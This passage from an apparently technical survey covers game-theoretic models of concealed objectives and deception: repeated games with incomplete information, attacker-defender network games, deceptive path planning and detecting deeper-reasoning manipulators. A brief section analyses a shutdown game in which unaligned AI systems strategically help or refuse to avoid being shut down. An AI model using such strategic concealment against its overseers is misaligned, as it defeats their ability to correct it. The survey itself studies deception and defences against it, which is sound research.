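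In Gan and colleagues' model, the follower picks one of a finite list of types to imitate. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower imitate any payoff function, and shows that the follower can always compute an optimal or near-optimal one under several assumptions about how the leader learns.

A leader that expects the follower to imitate another type can limit the damage by deciding in advance how it will treat each apparent type. Gan and colleagues found that computing the best such plan is intractable in general, whereas a leader facing an honest follower can find its best policy in polynomial time.

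## Equilibrium when both sides know that objectives may be concealed

A guard that expects feints gives less weight to what it sees, and an intruder that knows this has less to gain from feinting. Each side's best policy depends on the other's, so researchers look for an equilibrium. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler obtained the first general results in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. MIT Press republished this work as *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann and Maschler, 1995).

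### How much of a secret to use

In Aumann and Maschler's model, chance picks one of two payoff tables, $G_1$ with probability $p$ and $G_2$ otherwise. The informed player learns which one, while the uninformed player knows only $p$. They then play many rounds with that table. Both see every action, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs, which could reveal the table. The game is zero-sum, and the tables list the informed player's payoffs.

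Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, describe the informed player's dilemma. It can use its information for a quick gain, or conceal it to keep a lasting advantage. The benchmark is what it would earn by ignoring its information altogether and playing the average table:

$$u(p)=\mathrm{val}\big(p\,G_1+(1-p)\,G_2\big),$$

where val is the minimax value. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run average payoff is $\mathrm{Cav}\,u(p)$, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. (A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points.) An equivalent definition is

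$$\mathrm{Cav}\,u(p)=\max\Big\{\sum_m\lambda_m u(p_m)\;:\;\sum_m\lambda_m p_m=p\Big\},$$

where the weights $\lambda_m$ are probabilities that sum to 1.

The second formula describes a strategy in which the informed player starts by taking action $m$ with probability $\lambda_m p_m/p$ if the true table is $G_1$, and $\lambda_m(1-p_m)/(1-p)$ if it is $G_2$. The uninformed player's belief in $G_1$ therefore moves from $p$ to $p_m$ with probability $\lambda_m$. The informed player then ignores the table for the rest of the game and earns $u(p_m)$ per round.

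The informed player can't do better for long against an opponent who knows its strategy. Bayes' rule makes the average of the opponent's possible beliefs after a round equal to its belief before the round. As a result, the expected squared changes in belief add up to at most $p(1-p)$, however long the game lasts. To earn more than $u$ in a round, the informed player must act differently under the two tables, and this changes the belief. In a game of $n$ rounds, its average payoff $V_n$ therefore satisfies

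$$\mathrm{Cav}\,u(p)\;\le\;V_n(p)\;\le\;\mathrm{Cav}\,u(p)+\frac{C}{\sqrt n}$$

for some constant $C$ that depends on the game.

### Hide, reveal or reveal in part

In these games, an informed player should use none, some or all of its information, depending on the shape of $u$ (Renault, 2018).

Suppose the intruder comes back every night for the same room. There are no doors to watch this time. The intruder picks a room while the guard locks one, and the intruder gains 1 if it enters the room it wants. If the rows are "try the vault" and "try the archive", and the columns are "lock the archive" and "lock the vault", the tables are

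$$G_{\text{vault}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_{\text{archive}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average table has $p$ and $1-p$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In its solution, the intruder tries the vault with probability $1-p$ and the guard locks it with probability $p$, which gives $u(p)=p(1-p)$. This function is already concave, so the intruder should hide its objective completely. At $p=\tfrac12$ it tries each room half the time, whichever room it wants, and averages 0.25 a night. An intruder that always tried the room it wanted would average 0.5 on the first night and nothing after that, because the guard would know which room to lock.

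If the payoffs in both tables are negated, the informed player loses 1 where it used to gain 1, and $u(p)=-p(1-p)$. This curve is convex and equals 0 at both endpoints, so $\mathrm{Cav}\,u(p)=0$ everywhere. The informed player should now reveal everything. Each table has one row containing only zeros, and the informed player can choose that row in every round. Its first action reveals which table is in play, but the uninformed player can't exploit that information.

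In the third game, the uninformed player has three columns:

$$G_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average table looks very different at different beliefs.

| Belief in $G_1$ | Top row | Bottom row | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, −2 | 0, 4, 2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1, 3, −1 | 1, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, −1 | 1 |
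| 1 | 4, 0, 2 | 4, 0, −2 | 0 |

At $p=\tfrac12$, an informed player that hides everything earns 0, because the uninformed player picks the third column. If it reveals everything, it also earns 0, because the uninformed player picks the second column under $G_1$ and the first under $G_2$. But the informed player can earn 1 by revealing part of what it knows. It chooses the top row with probability $\tfrac34$ if the table is $G_1$ and $\tfrac14$ if it is $G_2$, and then repeats that row forever. The uninformed player's belief in $G_1$ rises to $\tfrac34$ if it sees the top row and falls to $\tfrac14$ if it sees the bottom row. The informed player then earns at least 1 on average, whichever column the uninformed player picks.

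### A guarantee that doesn't need a belief

The upper bound above assumed that the uninformed player knows the informed player's strategy. Aumann and Maschler also found a strategy for the uninformed player that works against any strategy the informed player uses. It uses David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on games with several payoffs at once.

In the guard's game with $p=\tfrac12$, the guard keeps one tally for the vault and one for the archive. Each tally is the share of nights on which the intruder tried that room and found it open, which is the guard's average loss if that room is the target. The guard wants neither tally to stay above 0.25, so each night it locks one room, choosing each with probability proportional to the amount by which its tally exceeds 0.25. With tallies of 0.35 for the vault and 0.30 for the archive, the excesses are 0.10 and 0.05, so the guard locks the vault with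 probability two thirds. In the long run neither tally stays above 0.25 by any fixed amount, whatever the intruder does. Choosing the room by a coin toss every night would guarantee only 0.5 instead of 0.25.

The guard depends on a complete record of the intruder's actions. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the uninformed player with a series of short-lived ones, as if a new guard came on duty every night. Aumann and Maschler's result still holds if each newcomer can see all past actions. If the record is imperfect, the informed player can sometimes earn strictly more than it would against a single long-lived opponent.

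The result also depends on how the players add up their payoffs. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) studied other measures of long-run success that don't depend on any finite number of early rounds. The informed player can still guarantee $\mathrm{Cav}\,u(p)$, but they give an example in which the game has no value, meaning that the uninformed player can't hold the informed player to the amount that the informed player can guarantee.

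### Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Aumann and Maschler's players repeat the same table, whereas a network attacker changes the situation as it goes. Zhang and colleagues combined the hidden objective with a changing state in non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. This is a zero-sum Markov game with one-sided incomplete information, which they write as

$$\langle S,\{A,D\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle.$$

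$A$ and $D$ are the attacker's and the defender's actions, $\Theta$ is the list of possible objectives, and $R(s,a,d,s';\theta)$ is what an attacker with objective $\theta$ gains and the defender loses. The first state and the objective are drawn from a distribution $P_0$ that both players know. Only the attacker sees the objective, which then stays fixed. At each step the players act simultaneously, then both see the two actions and the new state. Neither sees the rewards until the game ends.

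As before, Bayes' rule uses the attacker's policy $\pi_A$ to turn the belief $b$ into a new belief $b'$ after each action. The value of the game from state $s$ and belief $b$ is then

$$v(s,b)=\max_{\pi_A}\min_{\pi_D}\sum_{\theta,a,d,s'}b(\theta)\,\pi_A(a\mid s,\theta)\,\pi_D(d\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,d)\big[R(s,a,d,s';\theta)+\gamma\,v(s',b')\big].$$

The attacker's policy appears twice, once in the probability of each action and once inside $b'$. An action with a high immediate payoff may therefore be a bad choice because of what it reveals. The value is a concave function of the belief, as in Aumann and Maschler's theorem. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess at $v$ converges to the true value, and the maximising $\pi_A$ gives the attacker's equilibrium strategy.

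The defender can't use this equation to choose its actions, because $b'$ depends on the attacker's policy. The defender might assume that the attacker follows the equilibrium, but the attacker can sometimes exploit the defender even when the defender's belief is correct.

Suppose the guard's game lasts two nights that count equally, and the two targets are equally likely. In equilibrium, the intruder tries each room half the time on the first night, which earns 0.25 on average. On the second night it goes for the room it wants and earns 0.5, for a total of 0.75. The guard learns nothing on the first night, so its belief stays at 50–50 and every way of locking the rooms on the second night looks equally good.

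They aren't equally good. If the guard tosses a coin on both nights, an intruder after the vault can try it twice and earn 1 on average. Suppose instead that the guard tosses a coin on the first night and, on the second, locks the room the intruder just tried with probability 0.75. An intruder after the vault then averages $0.5+0.25=0.75$ by trying it twice, and $0+0.75=0.75$ by trying the archive first and the vault second. The same holds for an intruder after the archive, so the guard limits every intruder to an average of 0.75 without estimating what it wants.

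### The dual game

Zhang and colleagues find such strategies by solving a second game, the dual game, which builds on earlier work by De Meyer and Rosenberg. (They call the original game the primal game.) In the dual game the attacker chooses its objective instead of receiving it by chance, and an attacker who chooses $\theta$ gets an extra payment $\zeta(\theta)$. The defender keeps the vector $\zeta$, with one number per objective, in place of a belief. The value of the dual game satisfies

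$$w(s,\zeta)=\min_{\pi_D,\,\xi}\max_{a,\theta}\Big\{\zeta(\theta)+\sum_{d,s'}\pi_D(d\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,d)\big[R(s,a,d,s';\theta)+\gamma\big(w(s',\xi_{a,s'})-\xi_{a,s'}(\theta)\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

One can read $-\zeta(\theta)$ as a limit on how much more reward an attacker with objective $\theta$ may receive. If $w(s,\zeta)$ is at most 0, the defender can keep every attacker type within its limit. At each step, the defender chooses its action probabilities and a vector $\xi_{a,s'}$ to carry forward for each possible action and new state. After seeing the action and the new state, it looks up the corresponding vector. This calculation doesn't use the attacker's policy.

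In the two-night example, both allowances start at 0.75. Suppose that on the first night the guard tosses its coin and the intruder tries the vault. That attempt is worth 0.5 on average to an intruder who wants the vault and 0 to one who wants the archive, which leaves allowances of 0.25 and 0.75. On the second night, the guard can meet both exactly by locking the vault with probability 0.75.

Neither recursion is practical to solve exactly, because beliefs and allowances vary continuously. Zhang and colleagues adapted point-based value iteration, a standard approximation for one-agent problems with hidden states. The standard method updates its value estimates using the opponent's strategy, which neither player knows here. The adapted method stores values only at selected points, estimates the values between them with piecewise linear functions, and improves each stored value by solving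 a linear program. Separate sets of linear programs give the attacker's and defender's strategies.

They tested the method on attack graphs, which security researchers use to map how an intruder can get through a network. Each node is a condition, such as control of a particular machine, and each edge is an exploit that may turn one condition into another. At each step, the attacker picks exploits to attempt and the defender picks exploits to block for that step. The randomly generated graphs had 6 to 10 nodes, which produced games with 8 to 64 states and 54 to 676 actions per player.

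The baseline was multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from records of equilibrium play and then treats them as fixed. The attacker earned less on average against the new defence at every graph size. This is good evidence that a defender should keep learning during an attack when the attacker's goal may differ from earlier ones. It is weaker evidence about real networks, because the graphs were small and the defender knew the full list of objectives, their probabilities and the chance that each exploit would succeed.

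### Whether an attacker must reveal its goal

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their defence did better because an attacker eventually has to pursue its true objective, and doing so reveals it. They cite Rosenberg and Vieille, who wrote in 2000 that an informed player can't exploit private information without revealing some of it.

Rosenberg and Vieille's statement is weaker than Zhang and colleagues' explanation, and it fits the repeated guard's game. In that game, the intruder gets into the room it wants on a quarter of nights, forever, without revealing which room that is. It isn't exploiting its information, because it earns no more than it would by ignoring its own objective. But it is fulfilling its objective, which should reveal that objective according to Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

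Their explanation works best when reaching the goal takes several steps that reveal it and the defender can still respond between them. If a chain of three exploits leads only to the payment database, a defender who sees the first has two chances to block the rest.

Watching an opponent's actions doesn't help when the first action that reveals its objective is also the one that brings its payoff. Suppose the guard and the intruder play for a hundred nights, and the last night's payoff is far larger than all the others combined. The intruder then does best to conceal its target completely for the first ninety-nine nights. The guard's belief on the last night is therefore the same as on the first, and the intruder gets in half the time. The guard learns the target only from that final attempt, too late to use the information.

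How much the defender gains from learning the attacker's goal also depends on whether the defender can undo its earlier choices. If it has already spent its resources in the wrong place, the information may come too late to help.

### Moving towards a goal in front of a suspicious observer

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, studied such a game, in which an attacker moves through a graph towards one of two goals. After each move, the defender commits resources to one goal in proportion to the length of the move, and can't take them back. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true goal when it arrives.

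Their solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which adds two requirements to a player's policy:

- At every point in the game, the player's action must be the best one given its belief.
- The belief must follow from the other player's equilibrium policy by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies.

Bayes' rule doesn't apply after an action that no type would take in equilibrium, because its denominator is zero. The weak version of the equilibrium that Rostobaya and colleagues use leaves the belief unspecified then.

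On a grid where every move has length 1, the defender's equilibrium rule is to put one unit at the likelier goal if a move brings the attacker closer to that goal than it has ever been, and to put the unit at the other goal otherwise. An attacker that starts 15 steps from the likelier goal and ends up there always meets 15 units, however much it wanders. The defender doesn't have to calculate a belief to follow this rule.

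An attacker that wants the likelier goal therefore gains nothing from deception. An attacker that wants the less likely goal can gain by taking a route that approaches both goals, but if only this type took such routes, the defender would recognise it immediately. In equilibrium, the type that wants the likelier goal sometimes takes the same route, which leaves it no worse off, so the defender can't tell the two types apart.

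If the defender assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the attacker's two types, the likelier type stays with probability $0.4/0.6=\tfrac23$ on the shared route past the first point where it could turn off. If the attacker stays, the defender's belief in the likelier type falls to 0.5 and remains there until the paths separate and reveal the goal. The attacker's gain depends on how far it still has to travel at that point.

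Rostobaya and colleagues compared the equilibrium defender with one that used a fixed method of inference and always backed the goal it thought more likely. Both faced the equilibrium attacker on a 10×10 grid with obstacles. The equilibrium defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the true goal, and the other placed 11. The difference is small, but an attacker that tailored its route to the fixed method could do at least as well against it as the equilibrium attacker did.

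They also ran the comparison on 20×20 grids, with 200 random layouts at each obstacle density. Against the equilibrium defender, attackers that kept both goals plausible did better than attackers that pretended to head for the wrong one. Dragan and colleagues had found the opposite, but a feint works less well once the observer expects it. On grids without obstacles, the fixed method did as well as the equilibrium rule.

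### Concealing a map, and planting a false pattern

An agent may want to hide how it plans as well as what it wants. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025), an attacker plans with a simplified map that is detailed in some regions and coarse in others. The attacker must use the same action probabilities everywhere within a region. A defender who knows which map the attacker is using can place a barrier where that map is coarse. The defender watches the attacker for six steps and then chooses between two barriers.

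A type 1 attacker has a detailed map near the start, and a type 2 attacker has one near the goal. When the two types are equally likely, type 1 imitates type 2's path with probability 0.358. After seeing that path, the defender lowers its probability that the attacker is type 1 from 0.5 to 0.264, at which point both barriers look equally good to it. The attacker's average payoff is −0.841, compared with −0.978 when the defender knows its type.

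This is partial revelation, as in Aumann and Maschler's third game. Guan and colleagues found the same pattern from another starting point. When type 1 has a prior probability of 0.8, it imitates type 2 only 9% of the time, which again lowers the defender's belief that it faces type 1 to about 0.26. When the prior probability is 0.2, the belief is already below that level, and both types take the same path, so the defender learns nothing before making its only decision.

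Guan and colleagues assume that the attacker commits to its strategy first and the defender responds. After seeing the shared path, their defender picks each barrier half the time. A type 1 attacker that could break its commitment would then always take the shared path, because by their figures the rest of the game is worth about −0.35 to it there, compared with −0.67 on the path that reveals its type. To remove this incentive, the defender would have to raise the probability of choosing the barrier that hurts type 1 to about 85%. As in the two-night game, a defender that is indifferent between its options can still pick a bad mixture of them.

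Zhou, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced the belief with a statistical test. A blue team controls a moving object, and expects a red team to test whether its movements follow a particular false pattern or contain no deliberate disturbance. If $L$ is the likelihood of the movements under the false pattern divided by their likelihood without it, blue minimises

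$$J_{\text{primary}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log L],$$

where $J_{\text{primary}}$ is the cost of its real task and $\lambda$ is the weight on misdirection. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.075 increased the cost of the real task from 0.33 to 1.32. It also raised the average of $\log L$ from about −97 to −70. That is still far below zero, so the test would still have favoured "no disturbance". Blue paid four times as much to make the false pattern somewhat less implausible.

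The red team counters with agents inside the blue team who can see the false pattern and replace it. If blue would accept any replacement, red could plant a pattern of no disturbance, and blue would stop misleading it. Zhou and colleagues therefore represent blue's suspicion with a penalty on red for moving too far from blue's original pattern. Red reasons one step further than blue, but this isn't an equilibrium in which both sides understand the situation, because blue still doesn't know that the agents exist.

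### When both players have secrets

In most of these models, only one player has private information. In *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026), both players do. A blue player crosses a graph to a goal that only it knows. A red player increases the weights of some edges along the way, and only red knows which changes it can make. Each player sees the other's moves and uses them to update its belief about what the other is hiding.

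They solved the game by starting with a few strategies for each side, finding the equilibrium among those, adding each side's best response from the full game, and repeating. The usual form of this method requires a game of limited length, but blue could wander indefinitely. They therefore gave each side a default strategy for situations that its current strategies don't cover. Blue heads for its goal by the route that would be shortest if every edge had its highest cost, and red leaves the graph unchanged. They proved that, with these defaults, the method finds an approximate equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

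In their example, each player has two types. The table shows blue's average cost.

| Who has a secret | Blue's cost |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 18.76 |
| Red only | 20.3 |
| Blue only | 14.7 |
| Both players | 18.41 |

Blue's secret lowers blue's cost by about 4.1 when red has no secret, but by only about 1.9 when red has one. Red's secret raises blue's cost by 1.5 when blue has no secret and by 3.7 when blue has one. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that whenever one player's secret is worth proportionally more in the two-sided game, the other's is worth less. This follows from their definition of a secret's value as a ratio of game values, so it doesn't explain why red, rather than blue, benefited here.

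A blue player that must also guard against red's secret has less freedom to mislead. Against a red player without a secret, blue's strategy for the two-sided game improved its result by only 0.32 compared with making no attempt to deceive, while the strategy designed for that opponent improved it by 4.06.

The version in which only red has a secret also shows why an agent shouldn't always aim for maximum uncertainty. Red is type 1 with probability 0.8. At first both types change the graph in the same way, so blue's belief stays at 0.8, even though type 2 could do more damage with a different change if blue knew red's type. Moving the belief towards 0.5 would make blue less certain and score higher on Savas and colleagues' ambiguity measure, but it wouldn't make blue's journey any worse.

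### Outside zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same average payoff, and a player that uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least that payoff on average, whichever equilibrium the opponent is playing. Neither is guaranteed when the players' interests only partly conflict.

The shutdown game described earlier has an equilibrium in which both aligned and unaligned systems help, and the human shuts down any system that refuses. It also has another, in which both kinds refuse and the human shuts down any system that helps. An aligned system then earns $-1+10=9$ by refusing and $1-10=-9$ by helping. The human's behaviour makes sense if she believes that a system that helps is probably unaligned. Bayes' rule doesn't determine this belief, because no system helps in this equilibrium.

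Game theorists use further conditions to exclude such beliefs. One is the intuitive criterion. An unaligned system already earns 11 by refusing and could get at most 9 by helping, so only an aligned system could gain by helping. Under the criterion, the human should therefore leave a helpful system on, which rules out the second equilibrium but not the first. In larger games, several equilibria often satisfy such conditions.

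Repetition makes payoffs harder to calculate because, as *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (2008) explains, the uninformed player's payoff in each round depends on a belief that changes over time. The paper concentrates on equilibria in which the informed player reveals information in a finite number of rounds. According to *Repeated games with incomplete information* (2014), the payoffs of these equilibria account for every equilibrium payoff when players discount the future and the game meets a further condition. The proof is far from obvious, even though beliefs eventually settle down. Without discounting, there are counterexamples.

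In some cases, equilibria in which both players reveal their objectives immediately can approximate every equilibrium payoff arbitrarily closely. A manuscript with the same title revisits one such example from the 1960s reports, in which two people bargain over a pie with a cherry on it and neither knows how much the other likes cherries.

The informed player can also benefit greatly from the uninformed player's doubts. Economists call this a reputation effect, which Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, analysed in 1982. Suppose a chain store operates in 100 towns, and in each town in turn a different competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The chain earns 2 in a town if the competitor stays out, 0 if the chain shares the market and −1 if it starts a price war. The competitor earns 0 if it stays out, 1 if the chain shares the market and −1 in a price war.

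If everyone knows these payoffs, the chain will share the market in the last town, because it has no later competitors to deter. The competitor in the 99th town can work this out, and so can those in all the earlier towns, so every competitor enters and the chain earns 0.

Now suppose the chain has a one in a thousand chance of being a type that always fights. If an ordinary chain shared the market even once, it would reveal its type and every later competitor would enter, so it has a reason to fight in the early towns to pass for the aggressive type. With $k$ towns left, a competitor stays out if it believes the chain is aggressive with probability above $(\tfrac12)^k$. One in a thousand is above $(\tfrac12)^{10}$, so the first 91 competitors all stay out, and the chain earns at least 182 from those towns without fighting anyone.

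A small doubt can't have such a large effect in a zero-sum game, because the value changes only gradually with the belief. In the repeated guard's game, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the intruder wants the other room raises the intruder's long-run average payoff from 0 to $0.999\times0.001$, or about 0.001 a night. Leaving an unlikely type out of the model would hardly matter to the guard, but would lead the chain's competitors to enter 91 towns they should have avoided.

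## Manipulating an opponent that reasons less deeply, and how it can notice

In equilibrium, each player correctly expects the other's policy. Reaching equilibrium can require long chains of "I think that you think", but real players reason through only a limited number of levels, called their depth of mentalising. When two players have different depths, the deeper one can predict what the shallower one will conclude from any action, and choose its actions accordingly.

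The guard's game gives an example at each depth. An intruder who takes the door nearest its target, without considering the guard, has depth −1. A guard who infers the target from the door has depth 0. An intruder who takes the far door to mislead that guard has depth 1, and a guard who expects this and locks the room further from the door has depth 2.

Extra depth of reasoning can backfire. For example, a depth −1 intruder who wants the vault takes the left door. A depth-2 guard mistakes this for a feint and locks the archive, so the intruder gets into the vault.

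### Putting the opponent's mind in the state

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, set out the usual model for this kind of reasoning, the interactive POMDP. (The paper first appeared in 2005.) In an interactive POMDP, agent $i$ holds a belief over pairs, each made up of a state and a model of the other agent $j$:

$$IS_i=S\times M_j.$$

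A model predicts what $j$ will do. A simple model might assume that $j$ chooses every action equally often, or that it follows a finite-state controller, which switches between a few modes according to what it observes. Other models treat $j$ as a rational agent with its own reward function, abilities and beliefs. Those beliefs may be about $i$, which produces a belief hierarchy.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the hierarchy finite by building it from the bottom:

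$$IS_{i,0}=S,\qquad IS_{i,l}=S\times M_{j,l-1}.$$

A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the environment and treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the environment and about simple or level-0 models of the other agent, which corresponds to depth 0 in the guard example. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) compares this nesting of beliefs to hierarchical priors in statistics, where the parameters of a probability distribution have their own distribution.

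The example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the tiger's door gives the agent a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. With one action left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. Two growls from the left raise its belief that the tiger is there from 50% to 97%, so it should open the door on the right.

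In the two-agent version, the tiger moves at random whenever either agent opens a door. If the second agent opened one between the two growls, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is. The first agent should then be only 85% sure of the tiger's location, and opening a door would be a mistake. Creaks give some warning that the other agent has opened a door, but they can mislead. The first agent can do better by considering what the second agent knows. If the second agent has heard only one growl, it is at most 85% sure too, so it has probably kept listening.

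Each step therefore requires two updates. When the agents can see each other's actions and only the opponent is uncertain, the new belief is

$$b_i'(b_j',R_j)\;\propto\;\sum_{b_j}P(a_j\mid b_j,R_j)\,P(b_j'\mid b_j,a_i)\,b_i(b_j,R_j).$$

The first probability is the usual one in Bayes' rule, for $j$'s action $a_j$. The second accounts for how $j$'s belief inside the model changes after $j$ sees $i$'s action $a_i$. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents can't see or alter each other's models directly, so an agent can change an opponent's beliefs only by doing something that the opponent observes. The agent can use the second probability to predict the effect of each action.

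Solving a level-$l$ problem with $M$ models at each level requires solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), the memory needed to represent the problem and the computation needed to update beliefs both grow exponentially with the number of agents. An earlier solver handled five agents in total when the problem had no special structure to exploit.

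### Why an agent can't represent a deeper one

A depth-0 guard has a list of two possible intruders, one after the vault and one after the archive, neither of whom reasons about the guard. A depth-1 intruder plans around a guard with exactly that list. If the guard adds this intruder to the list, it becomes a depth-2 guard and can recognise the deception. But an intruder one level higher plans around a guard with the longer list and isn't on it, and this remains true however many levels the guard adds.

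Including every level at once doesn't work either. A guard who can predict any intruder's choice of room cannot coexist with an intruder who can predict the guard's choice and always enters the other room. If both predicted correctly, the guard would lock the room the intruder enters, but the intruder would enter the room the guard left open. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this limit to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which also arise from self-reference. The limit is closely related to the difficulty of giving two learning players a grain of truth about each other.

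A shallow agent can't represent a deeper opponent's reasoning, but it may be able to add the resulting behaviour to its list of possible behaviours, as a guard does by allowing for imitators. A finite-state controller could describe longer tricks in the same way. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) therefore generalise too far in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* when they conclude that agents with less depth are "doomed to be manipulated" by those with more. Limited depth still matters because a deeper opponent that knows the new list can look for a trick that isn't on it.

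### A sender that poses as random

Alon and colleagues simulated such a contest in the iterated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share $a$, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, it gets $a$ and the sender keeps $1-a$. If it refuses, both get nothing. The journal version of the paper, *ℵ-IPOMDP*, appeared in 2026 and differs in some details.

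The receiver has depth 0 and knows of three kinds of depth −1 sender. One makes random offers. The other two have a threshold $\psi$ of 0.1 or 0.5 and gain $1-a-\psi$ from an accepted offer, so they profit only from offers below 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. Both consider only the current round, and after a refusal they look for a higher offer.

The receiver refuses low offers from a threshold sender until the sender won't go any higher. It does best to accept any offer from a random sender, since refusing achieves nothing. *ℵ-IPOMDP* describes the refusals as deceptive, but "manipulation" fits better because a depth −1 sender has no beliefs about the receiver that could be false.

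A depth-1 sender also has a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, but it can simulate the receiver's reasoning. It imitates the random sender so that the receiver will accept everything.

A single offer does most of the work, as a calculation with the paper's settings shows. Threshold senders choose by the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.1, which gives their opening offer the probability

$$P(a\mid\psi)=\frac{e^{(1-a-\psi)/0.1}}{\sum_{a'}e^{(1-a'-\psi)/0.1}}=\frac{e^{-10a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-10a'}}.$$

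The threshold cancels, so both threshold senders choose their first offer the same way. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability $1/11$, or about 0.091. If the receiver initially considers all three senders equally likely, its belief after the first offer is as follows.

| Opening offer | Probability from each threshold sender | Receiver's belief in "random" |
|---|---|---|
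| 0 | 0.632 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.91 |

The last figure comes from $0.091/(0.091+0.004+0.004)$. It falls to 0.80 if threshold senders never offer 0, as a literal reading of the journal's formula implies.

The deeper sender opens with a fairly high offer, giving up some reward, and then cuts its offers sharply. The low offers don't reveal it, because a random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 as any other amount, so every sequence of offers has the same probability under the "random" hypothesis. In the 2024 version, threshold senders also repeat an accepted offer until the game ends. A cut from an accepted 0.5 to 0.1 therefore rules them out and makes the receiver even more certain that the sender is random.

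The journal version omits that rule, and its formulas would let a threshold sender reduce an offer that the receiver had accepted. The receiver could then gradually detect the deception from low offers. After an accepted offer of 0.5, three accepted offers of 0.1 would lower its belief that the sender is "random" from 0.91 to 0.32. Yet in the journal version's reported results, the receiver considered "random" the most likely type in all 12 rounds, so the simulations probably kept the earlier rule. The success of the deception therefore depends on what the receiver believes about threshold senders, as well as on the difference in reasoning depth.

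On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when its threshold was 0.1, and 70% more when it was 0.5.

### Four conditions for a deceptive policy

*ℵ-IPOMDP* defines a deceptive policy $\pi^\dagger$ by four conditions:

1. The policy is worth at least as much to the deceiver as any other, so $V^{\pi^\dagger}\ge V^{\pi}$ for every policy $\pi$.
2. In some rounds, the victim considers a false type $\theta^\star$ at least as likely as the deceiver's true type $\theta^\dagger$, so $P(\theta^\star\mid h_t)\ge P(\theta^\dagger\mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of play.
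3. The false belief leads the victim to act against its own interest and in the deceiver's favour.
4. The deceiver has greater depth than the victim, which therefore can't recognise the manipulation.

The second condition holds automatically if a type includes its depth, because the receiver's list contains no depth-1 senders. Their probability is therefore zero, and any other type is at least as likely. The paper therefore also states the condition for the sender's threshold alone. This version is not trivially true, because the receiver considers both thresholds possible and still favours "random".

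The harm in the third condition is the difference between the victim's payoff and what it would have earned if it had reasoned deeply enough to see through the deception. The victim can't calculate that, so it uses the difference between the reward it received and the reward it expected, $r_t-\mathbb{E}[r_t]$. This estimate can also be negative when there is no deception. For example, a receiver that expects 0.5 from a random sender will often get 0.1.

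The fourth condition is new in the journal version. It excludes a deceiver who reasons no more deeply than its victim, such as a player who lies about its rewards to someone who trusts the claim. The condition seems too narrow for a general definition of deception, but it identifies the victims who most need another kind of defence, since they can't add their deceiver's reasoning to their list.

### Noticing that no model fits

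A victim may be able to tell that something is wrong without knowing what. Alon and colleagues compare this situation to an ant colony with a parasite that looks like an ant but eats instead of working. Their detector, the ℵ-mechanism (named after the Hebrew letter aleph), checks every round whether each opponent type on the victim's list could plausibly have produced what the victim has seen.

The first check asks whether the opponent's actions are typical of that type. If the type acts with the same probabilities in every round, the victim can compare frequencies. Let $\hat F(a)$ be the share of rounds in which the opponent has taken action $a$, and $F_\theta(a)$ the probability that type $\theta$ takes it. The actions are typical if

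$$|\hat F(a)-F_\theta(a)|\le\delta\,F_\theta(a)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

This works badly in short games. A random sender has 11 possible offers, so over 12 rounds it must make at least one of them twice. That offer's share is then at least 0.167, 83% above the expected 0.091, so even a random sender would fail unless $\delta$ were at least 0.83. Alon and colleagues partly deal with this by letting $\delta$ vary with the round.

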